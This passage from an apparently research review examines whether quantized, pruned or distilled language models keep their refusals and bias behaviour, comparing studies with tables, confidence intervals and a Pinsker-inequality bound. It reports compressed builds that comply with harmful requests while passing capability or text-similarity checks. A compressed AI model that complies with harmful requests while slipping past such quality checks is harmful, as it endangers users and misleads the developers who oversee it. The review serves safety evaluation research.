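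The lower figures are also more reliable. BBQ and the word-association test are multiple-choice, while the 21% on FMT10K depends on a judge model, Llama Guard 3. In the team's own check, this judge overstated changes on two other open-ended datasets, where only 40–55% of the changes it flagged were real. FMT10K conversations also run for five turns, so a small early difference in a build's wording can affect all the later turns.

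Quantization most often changed the answers the original model was unsure about. On BBQ, 21% of high-uncertainty answers changed, whereas fewer than 2% of low-uncertainty answers changed on most datasets. On SocialStigmaQA, where the models chose "cannot answer" with near certainty, fewer than 1% changed. Rounding to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, compared with 9–13% for the four 4-bit methods.

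Changes in bias can also cancel out between social groups. Averaged over all the models, biased answers on BBQ fell by 1.1 points for short people and rose by 1.6 points for men. In the builds of Qwen 2.5 14B alone, they fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 points for men. The most extreme results were a fall of 14.1 points for short people and a rise of 18.6 points for men. Hua and colleagues describe both results as coming from the same model, but their detailed results show that they come from different models, one with 14 billion weights and the other with 0.5 billion.

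Wu and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation on WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype. In one 3-bit build, stereotyped choices rose by about 6 points on items about men and fell by about 4 on items about women, with almost no overall change.

The results for single occupations and identities are more dramatic but less certain. In a pruned Llama-3.1-8B, stereotyped choices for "secretary" fell by 53.1 points (95% confidence interval −77.7 to −14.1), while the overall score fell by 2.2. For Down's syndrome in a pruned Qwen model, stereotyped choices rose by an estimated 37.5 points, but the interval (−17.3 to +74.4) includes zero. These are also the worst cases out of many small subgroups, a few of which will show large shifts by chance. The evidence for cancellation between broad groups is stronger than the evidence for the size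 of any of these extremes.

### Refusals that change places

Refusal rates behave the same way. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights of 11 models at 16 bits and rounded only the key-value cache. They measured how often the modified models complied with requests the originals had refused.

With its original cache, Mistral-7B refused 114 of 320 harmful requests (35.6%) from a collection called HarmBench. With a compressed 4-bit cache, it refused 107 (33.4%). The drop of 2.2 percentage points hides a larger change in which requests the model refused. After compression, it stopped refusing 23 of the original 114 requests (20.2%) and began refusing 16 others.

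In Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same company, the changes cancelled out completely. The model refused 72.7% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench both before and after its cache was rounded to 4 bits, but after rounding it stopped refusing 40 requests and started refusing 40 others.

Xu and colleagues write in their summary that Mistral-7B "loses 15.2% of its refusals", a figure from AdvBench. That figure counts only the 50 refusals the model lost. The model also gained 44, so its overall refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points. But the developer's record of which requests the model refuses is now wrong for 94 requests, and the rate does not show whether the 50 requests the model now fulfils are more dangerous than the 44 it now declines.

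Random sampling cannot explain these flips, because the team always took the model's most probable next token and got the same outcomes on repeated runs. Mislabelling also seems to explain few of them. The judge agreed with human annotators on 94% of a sample of 200 replies, and the Mistral figure would have been 15.5% with human labels.

The study's capability measures gave no warning in some cases and a loud one in others. Perplexity on Wikipedia text and flipped refusals on AdvBench compare as follows:

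| Model and cache precision | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Refusals that flipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 5.22 | 5.37 | 15.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | 5.30 | 6.66 | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 6.43 | 30.96 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 6.86 | 62.12 | 51.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 6.52 | 44,985 | 90.3% |

Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by 3%, which would not have alarmed anyone. Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity rose enormously, and its pass rate on an instruction-following test had already dropped from 69.5% to 16.8% with a 6-bit cache. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose almost fivefold, but this was a false alarm, since the model kept nearly all its refusals.

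Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that perplexity is an unreliable proxy for safety, but in their tables it missed only moderate failures. Wherever more than 40% of refusals flipped on AdvBench or HarmBench, perplexity had risen about fivefold or more.

### When closeness in likelihood limits a change in refusal

There is a mathematical guarantee of the kind that the proxy rule needs, but its conditions are strict. For a given prompt, let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that the original and the build assign to every possible whole reply, and let $A$ be the set of replies that count as refusals. Pinsker's inequality gives

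$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of replies. Refusals are one such set, so the chance of refusal cannot change by more than the TV. The same limit applies to the change in the average refusal rate over a collection of prompts if $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is averaged over those prompts.

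The divergence must cover the whole reply, and it adds up token by token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\right],$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the prompt and the part of reply $y$ already written. The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms.

Take a divergence of 0.005 nats per token, a figure that matches the likelihood loss of one build whose compliance nevertheless shifted measurably. Over a reply of 128 tokens it adds up to 0.64 nats, and the square root of half of that is 0.57. The refusal rate could therefore change by as much as 57 percentage points. If the first five tokens always settle whether the model refuses, only their divergence counts, and the limit drops to about 11 points. To guarantee a change of no more than 2 points, the divergence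 must be at most $2 \times 0.02^2 = 0.0008$ nats for the whole reply:

| Tokens that settle the label | Nats per token | Nats in total | Largest possible change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 128 | 0.005 | 0.64 | 57 points |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 11 points |
| 5 | 0.00016 | 0.0008 | 2 points |
| 128 | 0.00000625 | 0.0008 | 2 points |

Ordinary 4-bit builds are nowhere near this. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The 4-bit round-to-nearest builds had a median divergence of 0.108 nats per token on ordinary text. If the divergence on harmful prompts were the same, the limit would be 52 points for a five-token opening. For 128 tokens it would exceed 100 points and rule nothing out. These limits describe the worst case. A high limit means that closeness in likelihood cannot rule out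 a change in refusals, but it is not evidence that refusals have changed.

The inequality also assumes that the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Many safety tests, including those on the key-value cache, have the model always pick the most probable token. Suppose the original gives 50.1% to an opening word that leads to a refusal and 49.9% to one that leads to compliance, and the build reverses the two. The divergence is about 0.000008 nats, but in such a test the build complies where the original refused.

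Felicio found that, over many tokens, the share whose top choice changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence was a poorer guide because the number of changed choices at a given divergence depended on the model and the text. The factor that converts the square root of KL divergence into changed choices varied fourfold across her pairs of model and text, and by 1.6 to 2.6 times between texts for a single model. Even when two texts are both harmless, we can't tell from the KL divergence on one how many choices will change on the other.

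Developers usually have even less information, only the loss in likelihood on harmless text such as Wikipedia articles. This loss equals the KL divergence only if the original model generated the text. On human writing, gains and losses can cancel, as they do in perplexity. Moreover, no measurement on harmless text limits the divergence on harmful prompts. For example, a compressed model that complied with every harmful request but was otherwise identical to the original would assign exactly the same likelihood to Wikipedia articles. Rounding is unlikely to produce such a selective change, but ruling out milder versions requires an assumption about how rounding errors are distributed between harmless and harmful prompts.

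A developer could avoid that assumption by sampling the original model's replies to harmful prompts and scoring them under both models. But the developer could then also generate the compressed model's replies to the same prompts and compare refusals directly.

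## Direct tests of the rule across model families

Kadadekar tested refusals directly and checked what the proxy rule would have decided without those tests. He used six small models from four families: Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, Phi-2, and Mistral-7B. He tested GGUF builds at successive quantization levels down to Q2_K, plus eleven 4-bit builds, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ. The results have 51 rows, six for reference versions and 45 for the builds compared with them. The reference is the 16-bit original for every model except the two 7B models, which use a Q8_0 build.

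Each build answered 735 harmless prompts, which covered summaries, question answering, code, creative writing and classification, as well as MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. Kadadekar measured quality with BERTScore, ROUGE-L and a coherence score that compares the meaning of whole sentences. Each build also received 468 safety prompts. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), an unreviewed report on the same 51 rows, lists these as 100 plain harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreaks, 198 BBQ items and 50 TruthfulQA questions. The refusal rate covers the 220 AdvBench and jailbreak prompts, so one reply changes it by 0.45 percentage points.

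Kadadekar counts a build as a hidden failure if its quality stays within 2 points of the reference while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. A near-hidden failure may lose up to 5 points of quality. In practice, the quality limit applies only to losses, so a build whose BERTScore rises by 8 points still counts as stable.

### Ten builds that a quality check would approve

Nine builds met the definition and one came close. Kadadekar's refusal losses are all multiples of 1/220, which confirms the prompt count and allows a rough 95% interval for each:

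$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{220}},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the refusal rates of the reference and the build, and $d$ is the difference between them. The last column gives the loss according to a model judge, from the rates that Banterhearts lists. Gemma 3 12B labelled most of these replies, but Qwen2.5-7B, itself one of the models tested, labelled those of the two Llama models at 16 bits and in GGUF. All changes are in percentage points.

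| Build | BERTScore | Refusal, by keyword | 95% interval | Refusal, by judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 | −74.8 to −61.6 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 | −68.8 to −54.9 | −37.4 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 | −62.4 to −48.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 | −31.4 to −14.1 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 | −29.5 to −12.3 | −21.8 |
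| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 | −22.5 to −9.3 | not given |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 | −19.8 to −7.4 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 | −19.3 to −5.3 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 | −18.4 to −6.1 | −3.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K (near-hidden) | −2.12 | −11.36 | −18.5 to −4.3 | −8.4 |

The intervals were calculated as if the two sets of replies were independent samples. Both versions answered the same prompts, so a calculation that used the individual flips would probably give narrower intervals. None of the intervals includes zero, but the five smaller losses could be below the 10-point threshold.

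The failures are concentrated in two formats:

| Format | Builds | Hidden or near-hidden failures | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q8_0 to Q4_K_M | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 67% |

Seven of 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds (64%) failed this way, compared with 3 of 34 GGUF builds (9%). The other four AWQ and GPTQ builds are all Qwen models. Their refusal rates fell by 14 to 48 points, but their quality fell too, so a quality check would have caught them. BERTScore fell by about 13 points in the two Qwen2.5-1.5B builds, for instance.

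The count of zero failures among the 22 milder GGUF builds is encouraging but not exact. Llama-3.2-3B refused 168 of the 220 prompts at 16 bits and 146 at Q4_K_M, a loss of exactly 10 percentage points. Banterhearts reports that no Q4_K_M build lost more than 2.6 points of BERTScore, so this build meets at least the near-hidden definition, yet Kadadekar does not list it. It may not be a real failure, since the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled all of its replies refusals both before and after compression. Even a true zero in 22 independent builds would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%, and these builds are not independent because they come from only six models.

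Kadadekar's definition covers only refusals, but answers to BBQ changed as well. The share of unbiased answers was 18 to 21 points lower in GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-2 than in the original models, and 3 to 6 points lower in AWQ builds of the two Llama models. On TruthfulQA, the AWQ and GPTQ builds changed by 10 points or less, which is too little to distinguish from noise with 50 questions.

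### Keyword counts and model judges

Kadadekar's second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the same label as Gemma to 89.9% of the 11,470 replies it relabelled. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.873, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 98.0% on BBQ, 91.1% on AdvBench, 86.1% on jailbreaks and 73.8% on TruthfulQA. Most of the disagreement concerned replies that supplied harmful content with a disclaimer. Sonnet labelled 371 of these as compliance that Gemma had labelled as partial refusals. Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds changed category under Sonnet's labels.

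This check is less reassuring than it seems because the losses that define the ten failures are based on keyword counts. They match the keyword rates in Banterhearts' report exactly. Two model judges can agree closely with each other but not with the keyword rule, and for several builds the judge's labels did differ from the keyword counts. At Q3_K_S, Llama-3.2-1B fell from 93.6% to 80.0% by keyword count but only from 100% to 96.4% by Qwen2.5-7B's labels. By the judges' labels, the losses for all three GGUF builds in the table are below the 10-point threshold.

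Mistral-7B is the least certain case. The keyword rule found refusals in 23.6% of the reference version's replies, while Gemma found them in 91.3%, because Mistral often refuses in words the rule doesn't search for. The fall from 23.6% to 7.7% in the AWQ build could therefore mean that the model refused less often or that it phrased its refusals differently.

Five builds fail under both methods, each losing more than 20 points by either one: the AWQ and GPTQ builds of the two Llama models, and the GPTQ build of Phi-2. For the four Llama builds, Qwen2.5-7B judged the reference and Gemma judged the build, so part of the loss the judges measured may come from one being stricter than the other. The exact size of the losses is uncertain because Kadadekar's summary by format gives maximum changes under the judge of 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, which are larger than any in Banterhearts'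 list of builds. The summary also gives a maximum change of 16.4 points for Q2_K but doesn't name the build. No human labelled the replies, so an error shared by both judges would go unnoticed.

### Different software for different formats

At Q4_K_M, Llama-3.2-1B refused 90.5% of harmful prompts, with refusals identified by keyword. The AWQ build refused 31.8% and the GPTQ build 25.5%, although both use only slightly fewer bits per weight than Q4_K_M. The Q3_K_S build refused 80.0% with fewer bits than either. Banterhearts concludes that the format matters more than the number of bits.

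But the software differed too. The GGUF builds and the 16-bit references ran in Ollama, which uses llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Banterhearts used the same prompt templates in both, but replies can also depend on how a program marks the start of a conversation or whether it adds a default instruction. Some of the loss in the AWQ and GPTQ builds may come from such differences. Running the 16-bit originals in Transformers as well would separate the effect of the software from that of the rounding.

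The quality scores add to this doubt. In the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-1B, BERTScore rose by more than 8 points and ROUGE-L by 26 and 27 points. AWQ and GPTQ round values differently, and neither normally improves a model, so such similar gains suggest a common cause. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) shows that the quality scores for AWQ and GPTQ builds came from separate runs, so a difference in set-up is plausible.

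Banterhearts offers another explanation for the gains, but it can't be the main one. A model that no longer refuses writes longer, more fluent replies to harmful prompts, and these score higher than a short refusal on text-similarity measures. But the quality scores come from the harmless prompts, which the original model had little reason to refuse.

A large rise in quality is itself a warning sign, so a developer could adjust the rule to flag every build whose BERTScore moved by more than 2 points in either direction. This would catch five of the ten builds, including the three with the largest losses. It would miss the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and Llama-3.2-1B at Q3_K_S. These five builds lost between 12 and 23 points of refusal by keyword. The two Llama-3.2-3B builds matter most here, because the judges' labels also show losses of over 20 points in both. A similar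 limit on ROUGE-L would have caught the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B, whose ROUGE-L rose by 17.7 points while its BERTScore did not change.

### Thirty-six correlations with mixed signs

Kadadekar also tests whether quality and safety rise and fall together by correlating a quality measure with a safety measure across each model's builds. If the proxy rule holds, the correlation should be positive, meaning that builds with better quality also tend to be safer. In each of the 36 pairings of quality and safety measures he tests, at least one model has a positive correlation and at least one has a negative correlation. BERTScore and refusal, for example, correlate positively in three models and negatively in the other three.

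Thirty-six out of 36 sounds decisive, but random data would produce nearly the same result. If quality and safety had no connection at all, each model's correlation would be positive or negative with equal probability, like a coin toss. The chance that all six models share a sign is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3\%,$$

so about 97% of pairings would split. The expected number is 35 out of 36. The pairings also overlap heavily, since they use the same builds and related measures, so they are far fewer than 36 independent tests.

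Even if the proxy rule's assumption were correct, results would often differ in sign between models. With so few builds per model, a real positive link can easily appear negative. If each model had an 80% chance of showing the correct sign, the six models would show mixed signs 74% of the time.

To show that quality and safety have opposite links in different models, the individual correlations would have to be reliable. An earlier analysis by Banterhearts, from before the 7B models had AWQ and GPTQ builds, gives these values for BERTScore and refusal by keyword:

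| Model | Correlation | Builds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.935 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.574 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.275 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.461 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.613 | 5 |
| Phi-2 | −0.694 | 7 |

With eight builds, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with five builds it must exceed 0.88. Only the correlation for Qwen2.5-1.5B is significant, and it is positive because that model's most damaged builds lost both quality and refusals. The mix of positive and negative correlations therefore shows that these data contain no stable link between BERTScore and refusal, rather than a link that runs in opposite directions in different families.

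Contrary to the rule, within models, builds with higher ROUGE-L tended to have lower refusal rates by the judge's labels. This correlation (−0.63) is harder to dismiss as noise than the others. Banterhearts attributes it mainly to the AWQ, GPTQ and Q2_K builds, so the change of software could explain part of it.

The rule needs a dependable link between capability benchmarks and safety, so the lack of one is still a problem. Kadadekar describes the signs as a directional screen and bases his argument on the hidden failures. He also adds a screening index based on refusal wording and a set of internal probes.

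### Simpson's paradox

Combining all the models into one correlation would give more data, but it could give the wrong answer. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds within every group reverses when someone combines the groups. Take three builds from each of two invented families:

| Family | Build | Quality score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 60 | 50% |
| A | 2 | 62 | 47% |
| A | 3 | 64 | 44% |
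| B | 1 | 80 | 90% |
| B | 2 | 82 | 87% |
| B | 3 | 84 | 84% |

Within each family, the refusal rate falls 3 points for every 2-point rise in quality, a correlation of −1. Across all six builds, the correlation is +0.96, which mostly reflects the difference between the two families, since family B has both better text and stronger refusal training. The highest-quality build of family A refuses the least, but someone who saw only the combined figure would expect it to be the safest in its family.

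Kadadekar calls his 36 split pairings a direct instance of the paradox. Strictly speaking, they are a milder problem, since the models disagree with one another and share no pattern that could reverse. The practical danger is similar, though. In Banterhearts' analysis, the combined correlation between BERTScore and refusal is +0.12, but it becomes −0.20 without the Q2_K builds and +0.49 without Llama-3.2-1B. The correlation depends too heavily on which builds are in the sample to justify approving a new one.

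### MMLU and ARC in the same builds

Most developers who rely on preserved capability measure accuracy, and BERTScore is a poor substitute for it. A compressed model can answer a question correctly in different words from the reference answer, or repeat most of the reference answer's words and get the one important fact wrong.

Kadadekar ran 285 MMLU questions and 200 ARC questions on the builds to check capability separately, but his paper gives no accuracy scores for the ten hidden failures. Two results for other builds in the Banterhearts reports fit the proxy rule. Qwen2.5-1.5B at Q2_K lost 35 points on MMLU and 48 on ARC, enough for an accuracy check to reject it, and its refusal rate, measured by keyword, fell by 50 points. Between Q8_0 and Q4_K_M, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 73.7% to 73.0% on MMLU (two fewer correct answers) and from 89.0% to 88.5% on ARC (one fewer), according to *Technical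 Report 125 v3*. Its refusal rate rose slightly, from 93.2% to 94.5%.

Kadadekar's study is therefore good evidence against approving builds solely because their text stays similar to reference answers. It does not show whether MMLU scores would have revealed the problem in the AWQ and GPTQ builds that stopped refusing.

### Accuracy and refusals in medical models

Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, compare accuracy with refusals. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each at 16 bits and as 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ builds. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are general-purpose chat models, while BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and Med42-8B had extra training on medical text. All versions ran in Transformers, so each original and its builds used the same software.

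The accuracy tests include MedQA, with 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and MedMCQA, with 1,000 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Each question in both has four answer options. To measure safety, the team gave the models 450 harmful medical requests from MedSafetyBench and counted refusals with a keyword rule. The requests cover nine principles of medical ethics.

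Twagirayezu and Mitra report changes relative to the starting value. For the 4-bit builds, these are the results, with the MedQA change converted into percentage points:

| Model | MedQA, points | MedMCQA accuracy | MedMCQA, relative | Refusal, relative |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 | 17.8% → 15.8% | −11.2% | +5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.7 | 29.7% → 29.2% | −1.7% | −17.8% |
| BioMistral-7B | +0.3 | 21.3% → 17.1% | −19.7% | no substantial loss reported |
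| Meditron-7B | 0.0 | 59.0% → 59.0% | 0.0% | −28.3% |
| Med42-8B | −4.1 | 27.2% → 26.0% | −4.4% | about −5% |

The important case is Qwen2.5-7B, which kept almost all its accuracy on both examinations after compression. Its score on a test for spotting false medical claims did not change, but the number of requests it refused fell from 168 of 450 (37.3%) to 138 (30.7%). A hospital that chose a model by how much accuracy it kept after compression might pick this one without learning that it now fulfils more harmful requests.

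The loss is 6.7 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 0.5 to 12.8. That would be too small to count as a hidden failure under Kadadekar's definition. Meditron's relative loss is larger, at 28.3%, but its refusal rate fell only from 10.2% to 7.3%, or 13 fewer refusals, and the interval for that loss includes zero. No original model refused more than 74.9% of the requests, so the refusal rates of Llama-3.1-8B and Med42-8B can have changed by no more than about 4 percentage points. At 8 bits, no model's multiple-choice accuracy fell by more than 1.9% in relative terms, and Twagirayezu and Mitra report no measurable drop in refusals.

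They conclude that compression affects accuracy and safety independently. Five models are too few to establish this, especially as BioMistral and Meditron had no instruction training and so had little refusal behaviour to lose. The result for Qwen2.5-7B supports a more modest conclusion, that preserved accuracy does not guarantee preserved refusals, which is enough to count against the proxy rule. This support is not strong, since it comes from one model and relies on a keyword rule, and the interval almost reaches zero.

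The MedMCQA scores should also be treated with caution. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, and Llama-3.1-8B scores well below that even at 16 bits, though it gets 53.3% on MedQA. Meditron has the highest MedMCQA score by far, but its other results look like those of a model that gives the same answer to every question. It scores exactly 50.0% on a balanced two-way test and 27.7% on MedQA at every precision. In a further experiment, the team made 4-bit builds with MedQA questions as the calibration text, and Med42-8B's score fell to 26.6% on MedQA but doubled to 56.1% on MedMCQA. The MedMCQA results may therefore reflect a faulty answer key or a preference for certain letters more than medical knowledge. Qwen's steady MedQA score is better evidence that its accuracy held.

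A different capability test would have changed which build was chosen for a safety check. Twagirayezu and Mitra also gave the three instruction-trained models 150 medical conversations from HealthBench, with grading criteria written by physicians. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49.4% to 38.0%, even though it had lost almost nothing on MedQA and its refusals had not declined. Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 23.6% to 22.9%. A developer relying on these scores would have checked Llama and not Qwen. However, each model graded its own replies, so a build's score can change because it has become a harsher or more lenient grader. In 19 conversations about emergencies, Qwen fell from 28.9% to 21.2%, but the sample is too small to show whether compression does more harm there.

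Both studies tested a 4-bit GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-7B, made with the same software and group size. Its refusal rate fell by 19 points in Kadadekar's data and by 6.7 in the medical study. Kadadekar did not class it as a hidden or near-hidden failure, so by his definition its quality score must have dropped by more than 5 points. Its accuracy on MedQA fell by less than one point. The figures are not directly comparable because the prompts and reference versions differ, but a build of this model would have passed an accuracy check and failed a text-similarity check.

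Neither study tested a model with more than 8 billion weights, and both measured refusals only with single English prompts. Larger models may lose less of their refusal behavior when compressed. Llama-2-70B flipped fewer MMLU answers than Llama-2-7B in tests by Dutta and colleagues, though flips on a knowledge test are only indirect evidence about refusals.

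## Studies in which safety survives compression

Most of the builds that Kadadekar tested had no hidden failure, and other researchers report that quantized models usually refuse about as often as the original models. These results are the best evidence for the proxy rule.

### Nine models at three precisions and six temperatures

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine instruction-tuned models from six families. They ran each model at 16 bits, as an 8-bit GPTQ build and as a 4-bit AWQ build, at six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. They collected about 322,000 replies, roughly 2,000 for each of 161 combinations of model, precision and temperature, and had an ensemble of six models judge them. Using six judges makes it less likely that one judge's quirks decide a label, although all six could share an error.

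In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit version had the same attack success rate as the original or a lower one. The clear failure was SmolLM3-3B, a small open model whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal describe it as the weakest of the nine even before quantization. They conclude that standard quantization is usually neutral for safety, contrary to the concern that low-bit models broadly lose their alignment.

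Nine models give only a rough estimate of how often such failures occur. One clear failure in nine is a rate of 11%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 44%, even assuming the nine are a random sample of the models people use.

A lower attack success rate is not always an improvement. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B 400 jailbreak prompts. The original model fulfilled 45.0% and a 4-bit build 34.8%, but the 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had become more likely to refuse in general without getting better at recognising harm.

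Prasad and Pal consider sampling a larger risk than rounding. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. If the model gives possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, it picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At temperature 0 it always takes the highest-scoring token.

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 60% chance of refusing each of 500 harmful prompts and a 40% chance of refusing each of another 500. It will refuse about 500 of the 1,000 prompts in every run. But whether it refuses a given prompt will differ between two runs for about 48% of the prompts, since $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$.

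Prasad and Pal found that, in the more vulnerable models, average attack success sometimes changed only modestly with temperature, while the rate at which decisions flipped reached 53.0% at temperature 1. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, found similar instability in four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Across 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, 18–28% of 876 harmful prompts got a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. A developer who samples one reply per prompt could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of compression.

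Rounding and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. Prasad and Pal's index of combined damage ranged from −0.195 to +0.045, so the two together mostly did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Xu and colleagues found something similar when they retested four models with heavily rounded key-value caches at temperature 0.6. The share of flipped refusals differed from the temperature-0 result by less than 5 percentage points.

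Prasad and Pal suggest, as a rule of thumb, that standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models, but that safety claims at high temperatures should report how stable the model's decisions are over repeated samples. The rule depends on how strongly the model is aligned, which a developer can establish only with safety tests, and it includes no condition on capability scores.

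### Sixty-six builds and no safest method

Kharinaev and colleagues covered more quantization methods. They tested 66 quantized versions of four models on four safety benchmarks. Four of the methods round a finished model, and two continue training with the rounding in place. Their own benchmark has 1,067 questions, and people labelled 4,268 replies to it.

In one study, models generally lost little safety at 4 bits. On a multiple-choice safety test, the 4-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B even scored higher on average than the originals. That result deserves little weight, however, because the test did not distinguish the ordinary Llama from an "abliterated" copy, which had been deliberately modified to remove its tendency to refuse.

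No method was consistently the safest. QUIK, which rounds activations as well as weights, gave the best 4-bit results for Llama but did badly on Mistral. AWQ was the best for Mistral but clearly reduced Llama's safety on the harder questions. Safety losses were larger at 2 bits, especially in Llama. AQLM, which stores short runs of weights as sums of entries from learned tables, was the more stable of the two methods the team compared in detail at that precision.

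Compressed models that had further training tended to be less safe. This weakens one argument for using capability benchmarks as a proxy for safety, which is that compression involves no new training and so is unlikely to change a model's behaviour. The argument applies to GPTQ, AWQ and most GGUF files, but developers who train a model to tolerate rounding may also weaken its refusals.

### Pruning and distillation

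Researchers compared quantization with pruning before most of the work on refusals appeared. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to report that quantization reduces task performance less than pruning does. According to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), Hong and colleagues also found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) similarly found that quantization mostly preserved the original model's behaviour on bias, whereas pruning degraded it quickly.

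These comparisons favour quantization, but they provide little evidence about refusal in pruned models. The pruning results from Wu and colleagues cover factual recall and stereotyped choices, so they don't show whether a pruned model that keeps its accuracy still refuses harmful requests.

Even if every model rounded to 4 bits stayed safe, that would not show that distillation preserves safety. A distilled model learns from a larger model's outputs. If those outputs include no refusals of harmful requests, nothing in the procedure teaches the smaller model to refuse, however well it learns mathematics.

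### Why the audits disagree

Prasad and Pal found that for seven of nine models, the 4-bit AWQ build was no less safe than the original, while Kadadekar found hidden failures in three of five AWQ builds. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

Small models seem more fragile. When Agnihotri and colleagues converted two models from the same family to a plain 4-bit format (INT4), the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose by 20.9 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and by 4.3 in Qwen3-4B. Kadadekar also found the largest losses in his smaller models. But size can't be the whole explanation. Kaya tested 4-bit rounding on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. One became more compliant in one setting, another became less compliant in a different setting, and the third showed no significant change. Xu and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights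 and found no cache precision that was safe for all of them.

Prasad and Pal's results suggest that strong safety training protects a model, since the weakest model failed. Kadadekar's results suggest the opposite. By keyword count, the original Llama-3.2-1B refused over nine in ten harmful prompts and Mistral-7B fewer than a quarter, yet Llama's AWQ and GPTQ builds lost far more refusals than Mistral-7B's did, partly because a model that seldom refuses has few refusals to lose. If Kadadekar's figures for Llama are even roughly right, a developer who followed Prasad and Pal's rule of thumb would have approved one of the worst failures he found.

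The quantization method explains part of the gap. Prasad and Pal used GPTQ only at 8 bits, where safety usually holds. Four of Kadadekar's ten failures came from 4-bit GPTQ builds, as did the loss of refusals in Twagirayezu and Mitra's medical test of Qwen2.5-7B. But Kadadekar and Prasad and Pal both tested AWQ at 4 bits, so the choice between GPTQ and AWQ cannot explain why their AWQ results differ.

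The choice of prompts can reverse a result even for a single build. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) includes tests of Google's Gemma-7B on harmful prompts in three languages. These are the percentages of safe replies:

| Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| 8-bit floating point | 92.4 | 48.5 | 57.7 |
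| 8-bit integers | 93.1 | 49.8 | 58.8 |
| GPTQ | 93.4 | 43.9 | 55.8 |
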